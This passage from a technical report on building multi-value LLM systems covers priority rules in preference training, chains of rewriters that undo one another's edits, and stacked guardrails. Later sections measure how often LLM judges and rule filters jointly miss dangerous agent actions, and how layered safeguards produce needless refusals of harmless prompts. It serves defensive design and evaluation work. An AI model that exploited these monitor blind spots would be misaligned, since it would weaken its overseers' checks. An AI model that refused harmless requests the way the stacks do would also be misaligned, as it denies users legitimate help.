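Someone also has to choose the limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) suggests looking for the score above which responses are usually acceptable. In its example, GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses with reward scores above −12 to be harmless. If the limit were set there, about one in ten of the responses that passed would still be harmful.

### Preference training with several objectives

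In preference training, the developer uses no reward model and instead shows the model pairs of responses, each with a winner, and trains it to make the winner more likely. The same pair can have different winners under different values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, measured how often this happens in 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of pairs, the annotators had chosen the longer summary, so quality and conciseness had different winners.

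The usual remedy is to train on a weighted sum of the losses. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted methods generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the change to the model that would improve each objective. They adjust the weighted combination towards changes that help both, and cap each objective's share of the adjustment at its assigned weight. On the summaries, this improved both objectives even with unequal weights.

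They also trained four models for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the results with two other methods, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the new method won between 53% and 77% of the time in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, its win rate fell just below 50% in three. The judge was told to put harmlessness first, so the evaluation had its own priority rule, separate from the training weights.

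Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) show in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* how a weighted sum can overturn an intended priority. Many training algorithms give each response an "advantage", which is positive if training should make the response more likely and negative if training should make it less likely. Suppose correctness is the main objective and brevity is secondary. A short but wrong answer might have an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +1 for brevity. With equal weights the sum is +0.5, so training reinforces the wrong answer.

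Their method leaves the secondary advantage alone when the two agree. When they disagree, it uses

A_main × [1 − tanh(|A_secondary| / |A_main|)],

where the tanh function never quite reaches 1. (This version gives the secondary objective a weight of 1 and omits a small constant.) In the example, the result is about −0.02. Brevity has nearly cancelled the penalty but cannot turn it into a reward.

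Yuan and colleagues tested this on six sets of mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model that originally answered 53.4% correctly. Ordinary training on the sum of the two advantages shortened the answers but cut accuracy to 43.6%. The new method raised accuracy to 56.6% and also kept more answers within the length limit. Part of the gain came from estimating the two objectives separately, but an additional test indicated that most of it came from the priority rule. Mathematics has clear right answers, unlike most of the values in a stack. The researchers also report good results with safety as the main objective and helpfulness as the secondary, in two models that handle images and text.

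### Training for strict priority

Developers can also build a priority into the training data. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a simple version as a baseline, preferring the more helpful response in a pair if both are harmless and the more harmless one otherwise.

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) have a model write several responses to each request, score them and then write an improved one. After removing unreliable cases, they train the model on pairs of responses in which the preferred one is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful. This matches the strict-priority formula, although they acknowledge that no one can fully optimise a large neural network for one value before starting on the next.

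They compared SPA with a baseline that used weighted scores to choose its training pairs. GPT-4o rated the responses out of 10.

| Training rule | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 6:4 in favour of harmlessness | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weights of 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weights of 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weights of 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA (strict priority) | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matched the most harmless baseline on harmlessness and was more helpful than all four baselines. The baseline's results also show that a training weight can be an unreliable control, since increasing the weight on harmlessness from 60% to 80% reduced the harmlessness score. Some of that drop may be chance variation between training runs, but a builder should measure a weight's effect instead of assuming that a higher weight raises the score.

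The priority sometimes reduced helpfulness. On a different set of requests, helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, while harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29.

### Mixing several models' predictions

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A system can run several models together, each trained for one value, and combine their probabilities at every step. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes this as choosing the next token from a linear combination of the models' predictions, with weights that the user can change. It also notes that running several models takes extra time and memory. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this overhead.

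Suppose a helpfulness model predicts that a response will start with "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "Sorry" with probability 0.2, while a harmlessness model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights puts "Sorry" ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. Giving the helpfulness model 60% of the weight puts "Yes" ahead by 0.52 to 0.48. Both models then continue from whichever word came first, so a small change in weights can turn a refusal into an answer instead of producing a response halfway between the two.

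A developer can instead train one model that takes the weights as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* develops this approach, which aims to cover the whole Pareto front. An operator or user still has to choose the weights when the model is in use.

### Modular Pluralism

Much of this work treats a value as one score that everyone shares. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) addresses conflicts between groups of people, which Askell and colleagues considered the harder kind. Its authors trained six small "community models" on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each model comments on the user's question, and a larger main model uses the comments in one of three modes:

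- To present a range of views, the main model summarises all the comments in one response.
- To reflect a particular value or group, it selects the comment that fits best and bases its response on that.
- To match the spread of opinion in a population, it answers once with each comment, giving a set of probabilities dᵢ over the possible answers. The system then calculates Σ wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the community's share of the population.

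The last mode is a weighted sum in which the weights come from facts about the population. In the first mode, no value has to win. That works for a question about politics but not for the router request, because the response must either include the steps or leave them out.

The researchers tested six main models, including Llama 2 and ChatGPT, on six tasks. The system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. When ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value supported or opposed an action, or could do either, the system raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.0%, compared with 65.9% when ChatGPT was simply asked to reflect diverse views. The system's answers came closer to survey results from several countries, but the improvement was 25.8% for the United States and only 9.3% for Nigeria, since the community models were trained mainly on American sources. Adding a model trained on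 African culture reduced the gap for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7%.

The main model strongly influenced which views reached the final response. On average, it included only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of the response's sentences came from none of them. Newer models may follow the comments more closely. Whoever selects the communities and their weights also decides which views count. *Modular Pluralism* warns that a hateful group could add its own model, and that a badly chosen set of communities could reinforce stereotypes.

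### Should priorities be explicit and fixed?

Priorities should be explicit so that people can review, test and challenge them. If they are hidden in the order of the modules, an engineer can change them just by rearranging the modules. Askell and colleagues wrote that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment, which is hard to do for a choice they didn't know they had made. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for strict levels, in which a system considers lower requirements only after meeting the higher ones. For example, a robot driving to fetch coffee should not weigh the coffee against a pedestrian's life.

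The main objection to fixed weights is that the right priority depends on the situation. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles*, argue that harmlessness should come first in education and helpfulness in creative work. Experts may need details that would be risky for vulnerable users. Priorities can also change within one conversation. A financial adviser might prioritize helpfulness while discussing a client's goals, and honesty about risk when the client is about to invest. Fixed weights can make responses too cautious in one case and dangerously permissive in another, and the *SPA* paper makes the same criticism.

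An explicit rule can vary by application. A company can set one minimum standard for a children's tutor and another for a hospital, much as IBM's OneShield uses different policy templates in different jurisdictions.

A fixed rule can also give different results in different contexts, because the scores it uses depend on the request. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that the request itself limits which combinations of scores are possible. For a bread recipe, the most helpful response is probably also completely harmless, so every rule would choose it. The paper applies this idea by rewriting training questions to involve several values, and it reports an average improvement of 4.6% when training for all the values together.

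Some errors that appear to come from wrong priorities come from wrong scores. Huang, Gao and colleagues describe a user who asks for a post promoting military aggression, is refused, and then asks for one encouraging a strong national defence. The second request looks harmless on its own, so no choice of weights will help if the harmlessness module doesn't receive the first.

Those replies do not fully answer the objection, because a system that adapts to context must first identify the context. If users can lower a floor by claiming to be nurses, some will lie. A safer design lets the conversation change how the system ranks responses above the floor, but lets only the operator change the floor.

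## Running rewriters one after another

A later rewriter can easily undo an earlier one's edit, even when the values have a set order of priority. The risk is greatest when a rewriter rephrases text that needed no fixing.

### How a rewriter learns to leave text alone

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to correct other models' answers. They had several open models answer 27,000 questions and kept 57,000 question-and-answer pairs after filtering. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then corrected the answers that fell short on helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and left the rest unchanged. The human annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections. They first wrote a harmless answer, then used the question, the original answer and the harmless version to write the final correction.

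The model learns to make the corrected answer as probable as possible, given the question and the original answer, which is the same objective Ngweta and colleagues used for their three rewriters. Ji and colleagues added a warm-up stage that trained the model to copy the original answer before it learned to make corrections, and this improved the finished rewriter.

How much the finished rewriter changes an answer depends on how good the original is. The researchers compared the model's activations when it copied with those when it corrected, and extracted a direction that works like a steering vector. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output from a direct copy to a much heavier rewrite than usual, and the amount of changed text rose almost linearly (R² = 0.93). A builder with access to the activations of a late rewriter that changes too much might therefore be able to get it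 to make fewer changes, although the experiment did not test this in a chain.

Across 11 models, a seven-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. These figures are the share of comparisons that the corrected answer won, minus the share it lost. (The paper's headline figure of 68.9% for helpfulness matches the average of separate tests of empathy and reasoning.)

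A single pass can still improve a response on one value and worsen it on another. On one set of harmful questions, the rewriter made Llama 2 70B's answers 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful. On average, it also more than tripled the length of Claude 2's answers and shortened Llama 2 70B's by about a quarter. A response that met a word limit may therefore exceed it after rewriting.

### What happens as corrections accumulate

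Ngweta and colleagues showed that three rewriters in sequence can improve on a model's raw responses, but a builder can't tell from that result how many passes to allow. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each round. In this system, the main model writes a sentence, a small rewriter corrects it, and the main model continues from the corrected text. The table compares the results with Llama 2 70B's uncorrected answers, using the same score of wins minus losses.

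| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

Helpfulness peaked in round 3 and harmlessness in round 7, so no single stopping point was best for both. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to increasingly wordy answers. The harmlessness scores vary too much for any single score to mean much. Each round also corrected a new sentence instead of revising the same text again. On mathematics problems, more rounds almost always helped.

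In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and checked whether each new version expressed the same degree of certainty. With the radiology reports, one of the Claude 4.5 models had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the changes in certainty came in the first paraphrase. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. Better prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

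GPT-5.4-mini made these comparisons. Its verdicts correlated with average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it is a reasonable judge of something people often disagree about. The models were only paraphrasing, but a tone or brevity rewriter also rephrases sentences that don't need to change. If an honesty module adds "may" to a claim, each later rewriter could remove it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) raises a similar concern about facts, based mainly on translation chains in which each model's output becomes the next one's input.

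### Four faults to look for

These examples are invented to illustrate how a later rewriter can spoil an earlier one's work.

| Fault | Text before the later rewriter | Text after it |
|---|---|---|
| A helpfulness rewriter restores removed content | "Dana is away until May." | "Dana is away until May, recovering from surgery." |
| A tone rewriter softens a required warning | "Never mix bleach and ammonia. The fumes can kill you." | "It's best to keep bleach and ammonia apart, as the fumes can be unpleasant." |
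| A brevity rewriter drops a fact | "Refunds take 10 working days, or 20 if you paid by cheque." | "Refunds take 10 working days." |
| A harmlessness rewriter reacts to an earlier module's wording | "Switch off the power before you replace the socket. A live wire can kill you." | "I can't help with work that could be fatal. Please call an electrician." |

Suppose a manager asks for a notice telling the team that Dana is off for surgery. A privacy rewriter removes the mention of surgery. A helpfulness rewriter then compares the notice with the manager's request, which still mentions the surgery, and puts the missing detail back.

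Refusals are vulnerable in the same way. Ji and colleagues found that their rewriter often added information to overcautious answers. This is useful when a model has refused for no good reason, but it could also undo a refusal that a harmlessness module had just written.

The bleach warning loses its force because the tone rewriter has no information that the product requires that wording. A rewriter can also make a text too strong, for example by changing "This medicine may cause drowsiness" to "This medicine causes drowsiness". Belem and colleagues found changes in this direction more often than the reverse. A check that only looks for the word "drowsiness" would miss the change.

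The refund rule disappears because no module is responsible for keeping facts. Each value may score at least as well as before while the user receives a wrong answer. A builder therefore needs to separately require that the final response keep the main facts from the original draft.

In the socket example, the safety module added the warning about the live wire. The harmlessness rewriter then treated the word "kill" as a sign of danger and removed both the warning and the useful instructions. Tests on raw responses might never expose this fault.

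### Giving one rewriter all the objectives

A builder can avoid some of these faults by replacing the chain with one rewriter that receives every objective at once. The most direct comparison comes from text style transfer, which changes a text's style while keeping its meaning. Goyal, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Style Transfer with Discriminative Feedback on Disjoint Corpus*, trained a single model to change both sentiment and formality. During training, one language model for each target style scored the output, and the rewriter learned to score well with both.

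Their joint model controlled style better and preserved more content than a chain of single-style models. They attribute the difference to the chain's erratic changes to content and to dependence between styles, which means that changing one style can disturb another. But the researchers trained the two systems differently, so editing in sequence may not account for the whole gap. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

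*Adapter-TST* (2023) reports a more mixed result. Human evaluators judged a model that changed sentences to the future tense, to the passive voice, or to both in sequence. The tense change succeeded 90% of the time on its own and 81% in sequence, while the success rate for voice rose from 74% to 85%. Sentences changed in sequence scored 2.56 out of 5 for preserving content, compared with 3.72 for tense alone and 2.16 for voice alone, so much of the lost content probably came from a weak voice model.

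*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the joint approach to values. Its rewriter receives a question, an answer, a list of objectives and an instruction to improve the answer on those objectives. It was trained on pairs of answers that people or models had ranked on each objective.

Suppose answer A is more harmless, answer B is more helpful, and the two are equally funny. This pair produces three training examples:

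- With "harmless" on the list, the rewriter learns to turn B into A.
- With "helpful" on the list, it learns to turn A into B.
- With "humour" on the list and an instruction to keep the quality equal, it learns to turn B into A.

If A were better on both harmlessness and helpfulness, a single example would list both objectives. Every example that asks for improvement on several objectives therefore has a target that is better on all of them, so the rewriter never practises sacrificing one listed objective for another. Training starts with copying, as in *Aligner*, continues with the equal pairs, and ends with the pairs in which one response is better. Removing the equal-pair stage lowered the average win rate by about 3.5 percentage points on each of two datasets.

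Yang and colleagues compared their seven-billion-parameter joint rewriter with an *Aligner* model of the same size that they had trained only for helpfulness. GPT-4 judged how often each one's corrections beat a reference answer. Both did so about 82% of the time on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the joint rewriter beat the reference 77.5% of the time and *Aligner* 72.0%, and on humour the figures were 83.0% and 70.1%. The comparison shows that training for only one value left the rewriter weaker on the others, but not that the joint rewriter would beat a chain of three specialists.

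Operators can also add objectives that were not in the training data by describing them in the prompt. This improved specificity, factuality and readability, but when the researchers added fairness, the larger rewriters scored lower on readability and factuality. The rewriters generally did better on the objectives they were trained on. A joint rewriter removes the handovers between modules, but it can still improve a response on one value while making it worse on another.

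Another alternative is to have the main model critique and revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues tested this with prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of revising answers against written principles, and with a separate self-critique method. The results varied by model. Self-critique made the Beaver model 12.8% more helpful but 11.6% less harmless, while the Constitutional AI prompts made Llama 2 13B 27.4% more harmless and slightly less helpful. A general instruction to improve an answer doesn't set priorities between values, so the priorities depend on the model.

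### Scoring every edit against several targets

A rewriter can also work in several steps while a program scores each step against all the targets. In *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting*, Baheti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to edit customer reviews so that their sentiment and complexity fell within chosen ranges. A larger model first wrote many versions of each review. Each pair of versions gives two training examples, one for editing in each direction, and each example's target ranges fit the version that the edit should produce. An original and 25 variations give up to 26 × 25 = 650 examples.

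For each attribute, a satisfaction score f equals 1 if the text is within the target range and falls in a straight line to 0 at the far end of the scale. The reward for an edit is

f(new) + [f(new) − f(old)],

added up over all the attributes. The model first learns from the edit pairs, and some versions then train further with extra weight on pairs that have a high reward. When the model is in use, the system keeps a new edit only if its reward, measured from the original text, is higher than the previous version's.

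Suppose sentiment runs from 1 to 5 with a target of 3.5 to 4.5, and complexity runs from −2 to 2 with a target of −1.5 to −0.5. A review with a sentiment of 2 and a complexity of −1 has satisfaction scores of 0.4 and 1, and leaving it unchanged gives a reward of 1.4. An edit that moves sentiment to 3 and complexity to 0.75 changes the satisfaction scores to 0.8 and 0.5. The system rejects this edit because its reward is 1.2 for sentiment and 0 for complexity, which totals less than 1.4.

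If the edit raised the sentiment to 4 instead, its reward would be 1.6 for sentiment and still 0 for complexity. The system would keep the edit even though it broke a requirement that the original met. (The real reward also includes fluency and similarity to the previous text.) A weighted sum like this lets a large gain on one value offset a loss on another. That suits style preferences, but a required warning needs a rule that forbids edits that remove it.

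The researchers tested the method on 250 reviews, with 25 combinations of targets for each review and at most five rewrites per combination. The table shows the share of targets met by models trained only on the edit pairs.

| What the rewriter received | Best of five separate attempts | Five rewrites in a row, unchecked | Rewrites kept only if the reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 82.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |
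| The latest version and the original review | 83.3% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

Without access to the original review, unchecked rewriting did slightly worse than five separate attempts, and the text drifted further from what the customer had written. Including the original largely stopped the drift and made rewriting in sequence worthwhile. The best version used the original, the extra training and the reward check, and reached 85.5%, but its lead over the simpler versions that included the original was not statistically significant. Access to the original seems to have mattered more than the reward check.

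The annotators for *Aligner* had the same advantage, since they could see the original answer when they wrote the final correction. In a stack of value modules, though, the original draft may contain private or harmful material that an earlier module removed, so a later rewriter should receive a copy with that material deleted.

### Rechecking earlier requests in image editing

The most developed systems for protecting earlier edits come from image editing, where users often make one request after another. In *EditAgent*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that looks at one step at a time can miss a later edit undoing an earlier one. In their example, a user asks for frosted glass in a window and then for more daylight. The second edit lets in the light but makes the glass clear again.

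EditAgent therefore adds a history check after every turn. A model that reads both images and text receives the original image, the earlier results and the current image, and checks whether the current image still satisfies each earlier request. If the model is confident that a request is no longer satisfied, the system attempts one repair and keeps it only if the step's judge accepts the result.

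On EdiVal, a benchmark of 572 sessions with three requests each, the system raised one image editor's overall score after the third request from 47.64 to 55.46. The history check can explain only a small part of this gain. A basic version with the check, planning and retries reached 49.43, and the rest of the gain came from more editing tools and better evidence for the judge. The full system took roughly ten times as long as the editor alone.

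Xu and colleagues also compared repeatedly editing the latest image with starting each attempt from the original, allowing four generated images per method. Professional photo editors preferred the fresh attempts in 102 cases and repeated editing in 28, with 14 ties. Errors in an edited image can carry over into every later version, much as the reviews drifted when the rewriter no longer had the original.

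*TRACE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The system keeps a list of active goals, each with the object, the property, the required value and the user's original words. If a user asks for a yellow sign and then a wooden one, both goals stay active because colour and material are compatible. If the user then asks for a blue sign, the system removes the yellow goal. A goal that the editor failed to meet stays on the list so a later edit can meet it.

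A repair must fully satisfy the current request. For earlier requests, the rule depends on the state of the image before the repair:

- If an earlier request was satisfied, it must still be satisfied.
- If the checker was unsure whether an earlier request was satisfied, it must now be clearly satisfied.
- If an earlier request had failed, it may still fail.

The system usually generates at most one corrective image, or two for some changes of material. If no repair passes, it returns the earlier result.

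Zhang and colleagues tested this on 56 conversations in which a user asked for a colour and then for a new material, running each conversation twice. In 108 cases, both requests still applied at the end. TRACE satisfied both in 96 of them, compared with 62 for the editor alone and 83 for the best competing method. When the researchers checked candidates only against the current request, fewer images satisfied both requests.

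The success rate depended heavily on the checker. Two other models described the colour and material in each image without being told what the user had wanted. By their descriptions, TRACE got both colour and material right in only 41 and 45 of the 112 images, although it still beat the editor alone (13 and 9) and every competing method. A builder should therefore score the final responses with a different model from the one that approves the edits.

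On the full EdiVal benchmark, TRACE scored 66.93 and the editor alone scored 64.93, but most of that gain came from a planning method developed in earlier work. EdiVal's instruction score records whether each request succeeded when the user made it, so it is a poor measure of both whether the edit survived and how well EditAgent's history check works. In a separate test of 16 conversations with eight turns each, retiring outdated goals worked better than keeping them all.

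### A procedure for a chain of rewriters

These image experiments are only indirect evidence about text, but their method carries over easily. Text even has an advantage, because a simple program can check whether a response contains an exact address or stays under a word limit. A chain of rewriters can use the following procedure:

1. Write down every requirement as something a program or a model can check. Include the main facts in the draft and how certain each claim is, since no value module protects them.
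2. Check the draft against the whole list and record which requirements it meets. Retire any requirement that a newer instruction replaces.
3. Give each rewriter the user's request, the latest text, a safe copy of the original draft, and the requirements it must not break. Remove anything from the request that the response must not repeat.
4. After each edit, check the whole list again. Keep the edit only if it meets the rewriter's own requirement and breaks nothing that was met before. Treat an uncertain result as a failure if the text previously met the requirement.
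5. If an edit fails, go back to the previous text and allow one more attempt, telling the rewriter which check failed.
6. Stop when every requirement is met, when a full round changes nothing, when an earlier version of the text returns, or after a fixed number of rounds.

With five rewriters and five requirements, each round takes 25 checks, plus any for second attempts. Fixed checks add almost no delay, so a builder can run them first and call a model only if they pass. The builder should set the limit on rounds by testing on the product's own responses. Two rounds are a reasonable starting point, since the second lets each rewriter respond to changes made after its first turn.

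Rejecting every edit that breaks another module's requirement can also leave the chain stuck when a solution exists. In the earlier three-module example, adding the 12-word disclaimer to the 37-word response would break the 40-word limit, so the procedure would reject it. The length module would change nothing, because the response is already within the limit. Every round would end the same way, even though shortening the answer would leave room for the disclaimer.

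When this happens, the system should give a single rewriter the safe copy of the draft and the full list of requirements, and have it make one attempt to meet them all. In the example, the rewriter could shorten the answer and add the disclaimer in the same edit. The system then runs the same checks on the result.

If the joint attempt also fails, the system needs a fallback that the builder chose in advance. If only preferences remain unmet, such as a friendlier tone, the system can return the best version that meets all the strict requirements. Otherwise, it can generate a new draft, send a prepared response or pass the case to a person. It should not automatically return the text from the last round, because the value that takes priority would then depend on which rewriter ran last.

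## Combining guardrails that block or flag

Guardrails that only pass or block a response cannot undo one another's edits, so they avoid most of the problems that arise when modules rewrite a response in sequence. Their mistakes still accumulate, because if any single guardrail can veto the output, each added guardrail is another chance to block a harmless response.

### The arithmetic of a veto

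A guardrail has two error rates. Its miss rate m is the share of harmful responses that it passes, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Under a veto, a harmful response reaches the user only if every guardrail misses it, while a harmless one gets through only if no guardrail flags it. If n guardrails make their mistakes independently:

- Share of harmful responses that pass = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ
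- Share of harmless responses blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If five guardrails each have a 2% false alarm rate, a harmless response passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the stack wrongly blocks 9.6% of harmless responses. The table adds an assumed miss rate of 20% for each guardrail.

| Guardrails | Harmful responses that pass | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
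| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.6% |

Each extra guardrail stops fewer harmful responses than the one before, but blocks nearly as many harmless ones. Suppose a product sends 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Adding a third guardrail to two would stop about three more harmful responses and block about 1,900 more harmless ones. A builder might accept that to prevent help with weapons, but probably not to prevent rudeness.

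The table also applies only when all the guardrails look for the same harm, which is often not the case in a stack of value modules. If only the privacy guardrail can recognise a leaked address, and it misses 20% of leaks, then 20% of leaks reach users no matter how many tone and toxicity guardrails run beside it. False alarms still accumulate, so five guardrails for five different values have the full false-alarm rate shown in the last row, even though none of them catches what another misses.

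One remedy is to limit the false-alarm rate of the whole stack. If five equal and independent guardrails must keep the total at 2%, each one may flag only 0.4% of harmless responses. Raising the thresholds that far makes every guardrail miss more harmful responses.

### When guardrails make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, and often a wrong one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two guardrails on the same set of responses, and let r be the correlation between their errors. They both err on a share of responses equal to

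p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the expected rate if the errors were independent. If each error counts as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, the square root in the second term is the product of the two standard deviations. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which is the difference between the actual rate and the first term.

If two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful responses, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same response 1% of the time when r = 0, 5.5% when r = 0.5, and 10% when r = 1. At r = 1, the second guardrail catches nothing new. A low r can be misleading when the miss rates differ, though. If one guardrail misses 5% and the other 20%, they cannot both miss more than 5%, so r cannot exceed about 0.46 even if the weaker guardrail misses everything the better one misses.

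The same formula applies to false alarms, but a positive correlation reduces them. Two guardrails with 2% false alarms block 4.0% of harmless responses if they are independent and 3.0% if r = 0.5, because they often flag the same ones. Five such guardrails block between 2% and 10%, whatever their correlations. Assuming independence gives 9.6%, which is close to the worst case for false alarms, but the same assumption is optimistic for misses.

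Guardrails that have nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some harmful responses are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two guardrails never miss the easy half of the harmful responses, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each then misses 10% overall, but 2% get past both, twice the 1% that multiplying their miss rates predicts. Eckhardt and Lee made this point about independently written software in 1985.

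### Fixed rules and language-model judges

The most detailed measurements come from guardrails that check an AI agent's proposed actions instead of its responses. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed actions. The dangerous ones included destructive commands and password leaks. The guardrails should have blocked 560 of the actions, and the table shows how often two of the pairs missed them.

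| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula above, r is about 0.43 for the two judges and very slightly negative for the rules and the judge.

Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent guardrails, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real combination does. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two guardrails, the square root of their product), and the measure is

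n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, this gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The rules and the judge score about 2.1. Complete overlap gives a score of 1 only when the separate miss rates are equal. With miss rates of 5% and 20%, for example, g is 10%, and a pair that overlapped completely would still score ln(0.05) / ln(0.1), or 1.3. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result.

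Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as pairs of judges from one company. All four of the original judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. (These scores count an action as missed unless the judge stopped it outright.)

That way of counting matters because a judge could also return "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It was the most accurate judge if referrals count as catches, missing 1.4% of those actions, but its miss rate rises to 9.8%, about average among the judges, if they count as misses. Adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges caught 21 more actions by the first count and 13 more by the second. The choice changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5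 look better every time.

The right way to count referrals depends on whether anyone reviews them. In a live chat, if no one does, a response held for review is in effect refused, and one sent without waiting is in effect passed. A builder should score referrals by what the product does with them.

The good result for rules has limits. The rules missed 52.9% in a collection of actions involving cloud systems, which they did not cover well. Yang's statistical tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but were too imprecise to establish independence. On dangerous scripts from another research team, where every guardrail missed most cases, pairs of rules and judges fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap. No test involved an attacker who adapted to the guardrails.

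Builders also need to test pairs of guardrails on both harmful and harmless material, because the correlation between their errors can differ between the two. The DeepSeek judge and the rules showed no significant correlation in their misses on harmful material. But each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and they had six of those in common, when about one would be expected if their errors were independent.

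Much of this should carry over to guardrails for text, although fixed rules are less useful there. A rule can detect an account number or a forbidden phrase, but not a subtle insult or bad medical advice. For many values, the only practical second check is another language model, and pairs of language models overlapped most.

### Refusals that no single safeguard causes

This arithmetic assumes that a guardrail gives the same verdict in the stack as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a stack where this assumption failed. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Five inspect the text or the model's activations and can block. The other two change how the model answers. One adds instructions that encourage it to refuse, and the other has it answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns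 a response from the majority.

The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined. They used 100 harmless prompts and then a separate set of 400.

| Share of harmless prompts refused | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| At least one safeguard, each tested alone | 0.60 | 0.90 |
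| Prediction if safeguards refused independently | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assembled stack | 0.83 | 0.995 |

On the smaller set, the stack refused all 60 prompts that some safeguard had refused alone, and 23 more that none had.

Much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.81 probably comes from the model's own refusals rather than from overlap in the safeguards' mistakes. The model refused eight of the prompts without any safeguards, and those refusals probably recurred in every separate test. If they did, and only the additional refusals were independent, the prediction would drop to about 0.68. The assembled stack's 0.83 is well above that, so the ordinary accumulation of false alarms does not explain it.

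Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that alter generation. When both are active, the model answers each altered copy of the prompt under instructions that encourage refusal, so the majority of answers can be refusals even if neither safeguard would have caused this alone. The safeguards that read the model's activations then assess a generation that the other two have already changed. The large guard model in the stack was not the main cause, since the remaining six safeguards still refused 82% of the prompts without it, compared with 56% for their separate refusals combined.

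This is interference, and it can also happen when a guardrail runs after a rewriter or on a model with a steering vector. In the earlier socket example, one module added a safety warning, which caused another to refuse.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to current products. Vicuna is far behind current models, and the 400 prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. A repeat on Llama 2 was uninformative because at least one safeguard, tested alone, already refused each harmless prompt, so the full stack could not add any refusals. Still, on Vicuna, testing the safeguards separately clearly understated the full stack's false refusals, by more than 20 percentage points.

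A vendor's false-alarm rate may mean little for another product. The researchers set one of the activation-reading safeguards to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but at the same threshold it blocked 26% of the 100 harmless prompts.

### Did the guardrail refuse, or the model?

Two of the filters in that study had a false-refusal rate of 0.08 even though they blocked none of the harmless prompts, because all the refusals came from the model. A builder who saw only the total rate might loosen the filters, which would not get users any more answers.

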